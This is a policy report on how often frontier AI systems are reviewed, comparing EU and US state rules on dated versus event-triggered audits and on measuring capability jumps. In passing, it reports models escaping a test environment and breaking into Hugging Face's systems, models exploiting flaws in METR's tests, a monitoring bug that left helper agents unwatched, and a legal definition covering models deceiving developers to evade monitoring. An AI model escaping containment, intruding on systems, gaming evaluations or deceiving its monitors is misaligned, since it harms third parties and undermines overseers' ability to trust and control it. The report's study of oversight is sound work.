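# Periodic and event-triggered review of AI systems, and the lag behind capability jumps

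## Why the timing of AI reviews matters

A review of an AI system is any formal check of a model, or of the company that makes it, that can lead to a decision. Reviews include tests of what a model can do, audits of a company's safety practices, risk reports and certificate renewals. Many are scheduled yearly or quarterly, but models can change at any time. A developer may release a stronger version a few weeks after an audit, or give the old version new tools the next day. How long such a change goes unexamined depends largely on whether the next review is triggered by a date or by the change itself.

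### Who reviews a frontier model, and what a review can change

The timing of reviews matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. They define the frontier by capability rather than training compute or cost because capability bears more directly on risk. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models or substantially extend what they can do, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

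A developer's own staff usually review a system first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, before deploying it inside the company. Outside evaluators come next, if the developer gives them access. Most have tested models remotely and before release, but that has begun to change. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that this revealed several previously unknown weaknesses, including a bug that kept the system from monitoring helper agents called up by other agents.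 The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test some models before release, and regulators receive reports on dates that differ from law to law.

A review can lead to changes in the product. Brundage and colleagues note that the two government institutes found safety problems which developers then fixed before release. A review can also change who gets the product. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and decided against general release, on the grounds that the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Lesser remedies include removing a model's tools or permissions and closing gaps in monitoring. If no such decision can follow, a review still produces information, but its timing matters much less.

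### One model, one audit, one year

In this invented example, a company sells a model called Kestrel, and an outside auditor completes the yearly audit on January 15. In the auditor's tests, Kestrel finds weak spots in a computer network but cannot break in without an expert's guidance, so the auditor accepts the company's safeguards.

On March 1 the company gives Kestrel a web browser and a command line. In May engineers train it further on the company's own code. On August 1 they replace it with a new version that could break into the test network unaided, but nobody reruns the test at the time. Customers use this version all autumn. The auditor repeats the test the following January 15, 167 days after the replacement and 320 days after Kestrel got the new tools.

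The first audit was accurate when the auditor signed it, but by August customers were no longer using the model it described. The length of the wait for the next audit was partly luck. Under the same rule, the wait would have been only 26 days if the model had been swapped on December 20.

Shorter intervals between reviews reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) give a hypothetical example that assumes quarterly reporting, four times as frequent as Kestrel's audit. A company assesses a system in January, then adjusts it daily through February with further training, new tools and new workflows. By March the system's capabilities may have changed substantially, even though the company could truthfully call each adjustment minor.

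*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of one major model release roughly every 110 days, or about three between annual audits. It also cites Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its models. In August 2025, the company described cyberattacks that humans still directed closely. By November, it was describing a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. If Anthropic's board had approved an audit plan that summer, the plan would have been based on the earlier kind of attack.

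Some parts of an audit go out of date more slowly than others. Who on the board can stop a release, or how staff escalate a concern, may stay the same for years, but a finding that a model refuses dangerous requests can stop being true as soon as someone discovers a new way to word them. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest annual or semiannual review for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture. So the January date may have suited the part of Kestrel's audit that covered governance, but not the part that covered the model's behavior.

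### Dates, events and continuous watch

A **periodic review** is due on a date fixed in advance, whatever has happened since the last one. Kestrel's audit is periodic. Nobody has to argue about whether a review is needed, both sides can plan their staffing around it, and evaluators can compare one year's findings with the next. Charnock and colleagues list these benefits along with two drawbacks: the date may not fall when scrutiny is most useful, and the developer has time to prepare.

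An **event-triggered review** is due when a specified event occurs, such as a new release, a gain in capability or an incident. The event or measured threshold that prompts the review is the **trigger**. Delaney and colleagues propose a detailed version for models that companies use internally. The developer would keep a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe, based on what the model can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings let it do. The developer would have to send the regulator a new report if the risk rose on any of these counts or a serious unforeseen incident occurred. The report would be due within 14 days if the change had undermined the old argument.

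If Kestrel's developer had followed that deadline and treated each new version as a trigger, a report on the August version would have been due by August 15. The same trigger would have missed the browser in March and the extra training in May, because neither was a new version. Delaney and colleagues keep a quarterly report for cases like these, in which many small changes may add up to a large one. A periodic review kept to catch what the triggers miss is called a **backstop review**.

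An ad hoc review takes place whenever the developer and the evaluator agree to one. Charnock and colleagues worry that developers will be more willing to commission these reviews when they expect good news. With event-triggered review, the parties agree in advance which events will require a review, so the developer has less room to time it in its own favor.

**Continuous review** has no due date because software or people monitor the system all the time. Software can log changes in a model's behavior or configuration and raise an alert. People can also do the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies on a lasting basis, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. The idea also has commercial support. In *Agile AI governance*, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga call for a move from periodic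 audits to continuous monitoring, and they cite as an example a monitoring product from Cognizant, where Banifatemi works.

Constant monitoring takes staff time on both sides, and it still needs triggers, because somebody has to decide beforehand which alerts are serious enough to set off an investigation.

### Gates and look-back reviews

It also matters whether people are already using the model during the review. A **gate** is a review that must finish before the developer releases or uses the model. A **look-back review** examines a model that is already in use.

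Who is harmed by a slow review depends on whether it happens before or after release. Suppose a review of the August version of Kestrel takes three weeks. If the review is a gate, it delays the release to August 22. Customers wait and the company loses three weeks of sales, but if the reviewers discover the break-in ability, no customer has had it yet. If it is a look-back review, the company loses no sales, but for those three weeks customers could use a model nobody has checked to attack other people's networks.

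A company has a reason to hurry reviewers when it can't release a system until they finish. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a release date. A slow retrospective review creates no such pressure, but that doesn't obviously make it better.

The time available to test a model before release has varied a good deal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, while METR had three weeks with GPT-5, according to Delaney and colleagues. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out a review after harm had already happened. OpenAI models had escaped the closed environment of an internal test and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two groups went to OpenAI's offices to find out how the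 models had behaved. They had planned on two days but needed six to examine roughly 1,300 transcripts, and the AI tools that helped them cost about $400,000.

A single round of testing can be a pre-deployment check for one group of users and a retrospective review for another. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, and announced it on April 7. Any test during those six weeks came after employees had started using the model but before outsiders could. Kwon and Casper add that some internal systems gradually go from being experiments to being relied on daily without any moment that counts as deployment, so there is no point at which to hold a pre-deployment check.

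Gates are event-triggered, since a planned release makes them due. Either a date or an event can trigger a look-back review, so the choice between the two arises mostly for these reviews.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the wider difficulty the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) restates it for AI policy as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, and credits the idea to work by Marchant and colleagues from 2011 and an earlier article by Lyria Bennett Moses. Courts face the problem too. In 2001, a US appeals court had to judge six-year-old conduct by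 Microsoft in an industry that had since changed. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant proposes that AI governance make greater use of soft law, meaning guidelines and standards without the force of statute. The pacing problem mostly concerns how long it takes to make or change a rule. The timing of reviews is a narrower matter, because even an up-to-date rule can set the next audit a year away.

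### The argument for triggers

The case for reviewing on events instead of dates has four premises.

1. The capabilities of AI models sometimes rise between reviews by more than the reviewers allowed for.
2. The rise changes the risk before the next review.
3. A review at that point would lead to a decision that lowers the risk.
4. Someone can detect the rise before the next scheduled date.

Conclusion: triggers leave less risk unreviewed than dates do.

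The first premise requires the advance to be unexpected. If Kestrel's auditor had expected a version by August that could break into networks, and had insisted on safeguards strong enough for it, the new version would have been a large advance but no problem for the audit. The second premise requires the new ability to affect somebody's safety. It might not if, for instance, rival models on the open market could already do the same thing. Delaney and colleagues would judge internal models by marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what is already publicly available.

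The third premise holds only if someone with the power to act responds to the auditor's finding and a useful remedy exists. Kestrel's developer could withdraw the August version or remove its command-line access, but it could also read the report and change nothing.

Only the fourth premise favors triggered reviews over more frequent scheduled ones. The first three might be satisfied by keeping the calendar and shortening the interval, with an audit every quarter. Gomez and colleagues explain that companies resist this because a formal audit often takes several weeks, and each one brings another round of interviews, document requests and follow-up for the same engineering and safety teams. Triggered reviews would require that effort only when something has changed, but somebody has to notice the change, and often only the developer is in a position to. *What Should Frontier AI Developers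 Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that reports prompted by significant changes could be more informative, but that they rely on developers to monitor themselves.

Economists have studied a similar choice in price setting. In some models, firms reset prices on a schedule, and in others they act once a price has drifted far enough from the right level. The difference affects how quickly prices catch up after a sudden shock. These models are only an analogy for AI reviews, since a late price change costs a firm some profit, while a late review may leave other people in danger.

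## What current AI laws make reviewers wait for: dates, events or both

Rules for frontier AI mostly combine fixed dates with triggering events, often within one statute. The main texts are a European code of practice and laws from California, New York and Illinois, all from 2025 or 2026. Under each, a developer must report on the risks of its own model when it makes a new release. Checks by outsiders are less common. Of the three states, only Illinois requires them, once a year.

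### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models on the European market. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way to meet those duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a 2026 amendment to the Act, the European Union described such codes as having "limited legal effect". Companies may rely on a code that regulators have judged adequate, but following it creates no legal presumption that they comply with the Act.

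A company that signs the code runs quick tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. It chooses these points and justifies them in its safety framework, the policy that explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. A trigger point can be a stage of training, an amount of computing power, a wider group of users or a new tool. It can also be a date, so a company could meet this part of the code using only dates. If the results are worrying, the company has to look more closely or carry out a full risk assessment.

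In a full assessment, the company identifies and analyzes the risks, then decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must finish a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and it writes up the results in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. It must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, so in effect it sets some of its own triggers for updates.

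The chapter's other examples of events that call for an update include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new uses, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. Better testing methods can also make an update due, even if the model hasn't changed. This would apply if Kestrel, the invented model from the previous section, could already break into networks in January but the auditor's tests were too weak to reveal it.

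A company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on the most capable models it has on the market. It can skip the update if the model and its tools haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model counts as no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment. For a company that releases a new flagship every 110 days, the rate that Gomez and colleagues cite, the six-month deadline would seldom be the first thing to prompt a report. The deadline matters more for a company that keeps one model on the market for a long time and changes it in small steps, none of which seems material.

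The company must assess its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff aren't following it. The assessment must consider how the company expects to build and use its models over the next 12 months. Under other parts of the chapter, companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, describe how they plan to develop the current model over the next six months, and leave a safety margin for capabilities that improve after the assessment. If these forecasts are good, a fixed review date does less harm because fewer capability gains come as a surprise.

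### Why a deliberate change must wait for its review

For most triggers, the company has to update the model report within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the event. But if it deliberately changes a model and offers the new version on the market, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before customers get that version.

The company controls the timing of such a change. Kestrel's developer would have known about the web browser weeks before March 1 and could have tested a private copy and picked a later launch date. The review can begin before the change creates a risk because nobody has to detect the change first. If a customer instead discovers a new way around the model's safeguards, the company can only respond afterwards. Some releases also cannot be undone. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds),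 the company cannot get the copies back.

The chapter describes 20 business days, about four weeks, as a suitable minimum for most kinds of model evaluation. A company that made a material change every month would spend nearly all its time waiting for results, so the chapter offers some relief. Companies needn't repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still hold. They can also treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an approved reference model if they foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, its scores on short benchmark tests are no higher (minor increases aside), and they know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. Such a model is exempt from the six-monthly update and the requirement for tests by independent evaluators. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, which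 is a long time if the reference model turned out to be dangerous.

The strict rule covers only changes that reach the market. If Kestrel's developer had given the browser only to its own engineers, it would have had a "reasonable" time to update the report. The company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, without waiting for the AI Office, which gets the report by the release date. The report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the Office already has an interim version and considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must therefore assess the risks before release, but the Office might review that assessment only afterwards.

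### Certificates for high-risk systems

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI inside a medical device. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. In some cases an outside body does the assessment and issues a certificate. Under the text the EU passed in 2024, a certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, and at most four years for systems on the Act's own list of sensitive uses. Renewal requires a reassessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the certificate hasn't expired, but this doesn't apply to changes from continued learning that the provider planned and documented at the start.

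A developer with one major release every 110 days would bring out about 13 models before the four-year certificate expired. For a system built on models that change this quickly, nearly all the protection has to come from the modification rule.

Neither rule applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law mentioned above, came into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028, for regulated products. A provider that has lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling units of it without certification as long as the design stays the same. According to the recitals, a significant change to the design after that date makes the full requirements apply, including conformity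 assessment.

This gives the provider a reason to keep an old design unchanged. That might prevent a risky upgrade, but it might also delay a change that would make the system safer. Any costly review triggered by an event can create the same problem, because a company can avoid the review by avoiding the event.

### Three American states

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first of three closely related state laws. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, followed on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, with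 some duties starting a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that passed $500 million in March 2027 would therefore not count as large until January 2028, however capable its models were.

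A large developer must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The framework must also describe any criteria the developer has set for updating it, so a developer can add its own triggers to the yearly review.

A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. In this report, large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how far outside evaluators took part. The three laws all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. No official has to read the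 report before the model is deployed.

Which changes activate this trigger depends on the word "substantially", and each large developer explains in its own framework how it applies the word. Kestrel's new version in August would surely count, but the web browser in March might not, although the European Commission lists new tools among its examples of changes that can call for an updated report.

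In these laws, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use needs no transparency report. Instead, every three months, large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a company's summaries were due on February 1 and May 1, then between those dates a model could be used internally for six weeks, as Claude Mythos Preview was, and launched publicly.

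The three-month interval is only a default. In California a developer can specify "another reasonable schedule" in writing. The amendment before the New York State Senate (2026) added that the new state office in charge of the act must agree to the schedule, and Illinois's wording also refers to its agency's agreement. A developer could perhaps use this clause to propose a report whenever a more capable model enters internal use. That would come close to the event-triggered reports Delaney and colleagues recommend, without a new law.

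In Illinois, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that earlier drafts of New York's law did, but legislators removed the requirement.

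The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and reporting requirements, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If a company stopped following its framework the day after one audit, the public might have to wait 13 months to learn of it from the next one.

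An earlier Illinois bill relied more on fixed intervals. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), as introduced, proposed a yearly audit and a public risk report at least every 90 days. The law that passed in 2026 also has a yearly audit, but the summaries it requires every three months cover only internal use and go to state officials in confidence.

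New York and Illinois also make large developers file a disclosure statement. The developer renews it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or earlier if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. This rule combines a date with a trigger, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details.

### Deadlines after an incident

The EU code and the three state laws all require a report after a serious incident. Under the code, a company has two days to report if its model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California allows 15 days for the first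 report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

These deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, or its model's part in it. Suppose someone used Kestrel to break into a company's network on September 1, and the developer found out on November 1. A report on November 6 would come 66 days after the attack and still meet the EU's five-day deadline.

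The states count fewer things as incidents than the EU code does. The theft of a model's parameters, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. No actual harm is required if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. That would probably not have counted under the states' definitions unless the models had deceived OpenAI in this way or somebody had been hurt, but it seems to fall under the EU code's five-day deadline.

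A gain in capability is not an incident under any of these rules. Suppose researchers discover in October that a model released in June can do something dangerous, but nobody has yet used it to cause harm. Under the EU code, the discovery could require the company to update its model report. The laws in the three states would not require a review unless the company modified the model, though the company's own framework might.

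### A city, a federal framework and a count of patients

New York City has an older and simpler rule. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how it scores them. The employer needs an audit before first using the tool and every year after that, but a new version of the software doesn't make the next audit due sooner.

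The US federal government ties its process to model releases. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). If evaluations take the 20 business days that the EU code suggests, one round would fill almost the whole period, leaving little time to fix a problem and test again.

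Utah officials have tried basing changes in review on the number of patients instead of the number of days. Since October 5, 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has issued acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward. Review then becomes periodic, with the physician checking only a weekly sample.

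Counting patients ties the amount of checking to the number of people at risk. With 20 new patients a day, the physician would approve prescriptions for five days. With two a day, gathering the same amount of evidence would take 50 days. But a count alone doesn't detect changes in the AI. If the company replaced the model after the 600th patient, the physician would learn little about the new model from the earlier 500 cases, and the weekly sample might take some time to reveal a problem.

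### When lawmakers review the rules

Governments also review the rules themselves, mostly on fixed dates. Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which can go out of date as training methods improve. The definitions change only if the legislature acts on the advice. Officials in New York and Illinois will write yearly reports that can recommend changes to their laws, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

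The AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter suggested revising it on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. These reviews address the pacing problem because they can keep a rule current, but they don't make anyone look at a particular model sooner.

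### Which reviews run on dates, and what they test

The table leaves out the disclosure statements and reviews of the laws themselves, because neither is a check on a model or on how its developer manages risk.

| Rule | What is reviewed | Interval | Triggering events | Gate or look-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: quick tests | The model, during development and use | Set by the company, if it uses dates | Set by the company, such as a training stage or new tool | Either |
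| EU code: full assessment and model report | The model's risks and safeguards | Six months for the most capable models, with three exceptions | Release, material change, incident, new evidence | Gate for releases and deliberate changes on the market; otherwise look-back |
| EU code: framework assessment | Whether the safety framework is adequate and staff follow it | 12 months | Reason to think either is no longer true | Look-back |
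| EU AI Act, 2024 text: high-risk certificates | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Four or five years at most | Substantial modification | Gate at first; renewal is a look-back |
| California, New York, Illinois: framework review | The safety framework | One year | None in the statute; companies can add their own | Look-back |
| California, New York, Illinois: transparency report | The developer's risk assessments for a model | None | New or substantially modified model | Gate, but publication on launch day is enough |
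| California, New York, Illinois: internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Three months, or another reasonable schedule | None | Look-back |
| Illinois: independent audit | Compliance with framework and reporting duties | One year, from 2028 | None | Look-back |
| EU code and the three states: incident report | The incident and the model's part in it | None for the first report | Serious incident | Look-back |
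| New York City: bias audit | The hiring tool's results for different groups | One year | None after first use | Gate, then look-back |
| US federal framework (voluntary) | The model | None | Planned release | Gate |
| Utah pilot | The AI's prescriptions | Weekly after the 500th patient | 100th and 500th patients | Gate, then look-back |

Four of the 12 rules depend only on dates once a company is covered: the states' framework reviews, their internal-use summaries, the Illinois audit and New York City's bias audit. Three depend only on events, four can combine events with dates, and Utah's depends on the number of patients. None of the frontier laws relies only on dates, because each state that requires a yearly review also requires a report with every new model.

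In the three states, however, the triggers produce only reports that developers write about themselves. Illinois also requires an outside audit, but on a fixed date, and the auditor doesn't have to test a model. The auditor could find that a company had complied fully even though its model had become much more dangerous since the last audit. New York City's audit also happens on a fixed date, but it examines what the software does.

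A yearly date may suit the Illinois audit fairly well, since much of what the auditor checks is governance, which changes slowly. If Kestrel's framework required the break-in test on every new version and the developer didn't run it in August, the auditor should also notice that in January. But if the framework required the test only once a year, the developer could sell the August version untested all autumn and still pass the audit. Quarterly compliance audits wouldn't change that, because the company's framework would still determine when the next test was due.

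## Capability jumps: what counts as one, and how often they occur

The argument for event-triggered review starts from the premise that capabilities sometimes rise by more than reviewers allowed for. Whether they do depends on how far progress departs from the forecast, not just on how fast it is.

### Measuring a jump against the review interval

One way to measure the departure from the trend is the jump ratio, which is the gain since the last review divided by the gain the trend predicted for the same period. A ratio of 1 means progress matched the forecast, and a ratio of 2 means the model gained in one interval what reviewers had expected over two.

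Both gains must be measured on a scale where the trend is a straight line. For a capability that doubles at regular intervals, the natural unit is the doubling. Suppose Kestrel's auditor expects the length of hacking tasks the model can complete to double three times by next January. If it doubles six times, the jump ratio is 2, although the length has grown 64-fold instead of the expected 8-fold.

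The ratio also depends on how often reviewers look. Suppose a new model adds six months of progress in a single day, on top of the usual trend. Quarterly reviewers expect three months of progress and find nine, a ratio of 3. Yearly reviewers expect 12 and find 18, a ratio of 1.5.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* uses a related measure for the history of technology: how many years ahead of the previous trend an advance was. Ten to 100 years of progress in one step counts as a moderate discontinuity, and 100 or more as a large one. Across 37 technological trends, the group found ten clear cases of large discontinuities and five of moderate ones. AI is very unlikely to reach even the moderate threshold. If a capability doubles every four months, ten years of progress means 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. But a model that arrives only four months early could still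 disrupt a six-monthly review schedule.

### How steady growth outruns a schedule

If a capability doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months. With a four-month doubling time, it grows 8-fold in a year, 2.8-fold in six months and 1.7-fold in three, and the jump ratio is 1 in every case.

Suppose Kestrel's auditor accepts safeguards on January 15 that would be adequate for a model twice as capable. If capability doubles every four months, Kestrel reaches that limit on May 15, and for the next eight months customers use a model that the audit no longer covers, though nothing unexpected has happened. A safety margin of *M* lasts *D* × log₂ *M* months, where *D* is the doubling time in months. At this rate, the margin must be 8-fold to last a year but only 1.7-fold to last a quarter.

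The auditor can solve this problem without a trigger by coming back sooner or insisting on stronger safeguards. Triggers have an advantage only when the ratio rises well above 1.

### Four reasons a score can leap

The simplest reason for a capability jump is that a developer has trained a better model. Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known recent case. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. The company's best score had been rising by nearly 16 points a year. Judging by the chart Anthropic published, it then rose about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, about three times the earlier rate. Anthropic attributed the gain to human research and kept the details secret. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was back on the old trend.

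A release can also reveal progress that the developer made months earlier, as the launch of GPT-4 did. An outside reviewer might have called the launch a jump, but a reviewer inside the company would have known about the progress for months.

Better tools or prompts can raise a score without any change to the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues showed Google's PaLM model a few examples with the reasoning written out, and the share of grade-school math problems it solved rose from 18% to 57%. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.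 Reviewers who wait for a new model would miss these gains.

METR often expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. This measure can exaggerate a gain. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

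### The dispute over emergent abilities

An older argument about AI jumps also depended on how abilities were measured. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of the paper's examples, arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better than chance.

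*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent leaps in ability came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each symbol of an answer right with probability *p*, it gets all *L* symbols right with probability of about *p*^*L*. For a ten-symbol answer, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.8 and then 0.95 raises the score from 0.6% to 11% and then 60%. With partial credit, the sudden rise became a smooth curve. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two harsh scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities. The researchers also deliberately produced "emergence" in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh score.

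This weakens the case for unpredictable jumps, but some dangers are all-or-nothing. If breaking into a network takes ten steps in a row, an attacker who manages only nine hasn't broken in. A model that improves steadily at each step could go from almost never succeeding to succeeding most of the time within a year. The jump in risk would be real, but testers who had measured the individual steps could have forecast it.

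Later research has supported parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their general prediction error fell below a threshold, even when measured with a smooth score. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared about 100 public models and predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from the performance of weaker models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) trained small models directly on a task and used the results to predict when ordinary models would start to succeed. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute. That gives a reviewer some warning, but a new generation of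 models can use more than four times the compute of the previous one.

### Time horizons show trends better than jumps

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group estimates an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt more than 100 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each agent six times on every task, then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can manage, not how long the agent can work alone.

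From 2019 to 2025, the best horizon doubled about every 196 days. Progress has been faster since 2023. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 129 days after a later correction, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158.

Between yearly reviews, a doubling time of 196 days implies 3.6-fold growth, while 129 days implies 7-fold. A reviewer who planned for the slower rate would see a jump ratio of 1.5 even if the faster trend held perfectly. The confidence interval for the 129-day estimate alone allows for 5-fold to 11-fold growth.

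Trends are still the more reliable part of the record. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

For a single model, the uncertainty can be larger than the jump. METR estimated a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That is 1.3 doublings, compared with the 0.6 predicted by a 129-day doubling time, which gives a jump ratio of 2.2. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66, so the ratio could be anywhere from near zero, meaning almost no progress, to above 6. The interval covers about 15 months of progress at the recent rate, so a jump large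 enough to matter to a six-monthly review could go undetected within it.

In May 2026 METR warned that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Some models also exploited flaws in the tests. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

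### Two changes of pace and one disputed step

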